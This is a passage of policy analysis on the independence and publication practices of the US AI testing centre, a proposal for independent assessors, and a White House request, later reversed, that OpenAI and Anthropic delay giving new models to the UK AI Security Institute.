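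The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

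Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No published evidence shows that it has. Testers could also face pressure to support restrictions. Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and testers may find it harder to report that a model is safe enough if their managers want to restrict it.

Supporters of the move argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because independent testers can't protect anyone if they are ignored. In June the centre formally belonged to the Commerce Department, but by Transformer's account it played only a peripheral part in the decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Kratsios has also told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources.

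Britain's experience suggests that failing to publish is a bigger problem than being close to political leaders. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, served as the institute's interim director. But the institute regularly publishes its methods and results, so outsiders have some chance of noticing if ministers interfere. Letting the American centre publish again would probably do more for its credibility than changing whom it reports to.

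As another check on the classified process, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

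An extra assessor would take time and money. The Federation replies that the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. This addresses the cost better than the delay, because a 30-day review leaves little time for a second opinion. The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the Defense Department, which would choose them and already pays for their work. Each centre would be another place where secrets could leak. Even so, the proposal would let someone other than the NSA catch a mistake in the NSA's standard.

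### Making British testers wait

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Mint's account of the report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

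Politico's sources were that official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so the evidence for the request is fairly good. The White House gave Bloomberg no immediate comment. In its statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, and that "no country can tackle" the risks "alone".

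Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. The company planned to widen access to partners at home and abroad in coordination with the US government, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report. This is consistent with the request, but Anthropic declined to comment on whether it was the reason. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee and added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

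The American argument has some merit. If a new model can break into government networks, officials will want to repair their own before more people get access, and sharing the model with even a trusted ally adds another place from which it could leak. The same reasoning supports giving defenders access before the public. But the two governments could test the model at the same time, under the same security rules, without delaying American repairs.

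A second tester who starts late may not finish before the release. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and released the model on 17 November. If the US government had begun an exclusive 30-day review on 26 October, the review would have ended on 25 November, eight days after the release. UK AISI, which tested the model from 10 to 13 November, could not have started until after the public had access, unless OpenAI had postponed the release.

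Developers would also lose a chance to fix safeguards before attackers can try them. Suppose each government has a 60% chance of finding a given jailbreak. One government testing alone would miss it 40% of the time, while two testing independently would both miss it only 16% of the time. In practice, testers share methods, so the benefit would be smaller, but the flaws that companies credit to UK AISI in their own documents suggest it is considerable.

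The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, which is good evidence that access had resumed, at least at OpenAI.

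British access now depends on the White House allowing it as well as on the companies' goodwill. Neither the request nor its reversal appears to have been published, so another request could also be made without an announcement. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that Britain needs to develop more of its own technology to have a greater say over AI.
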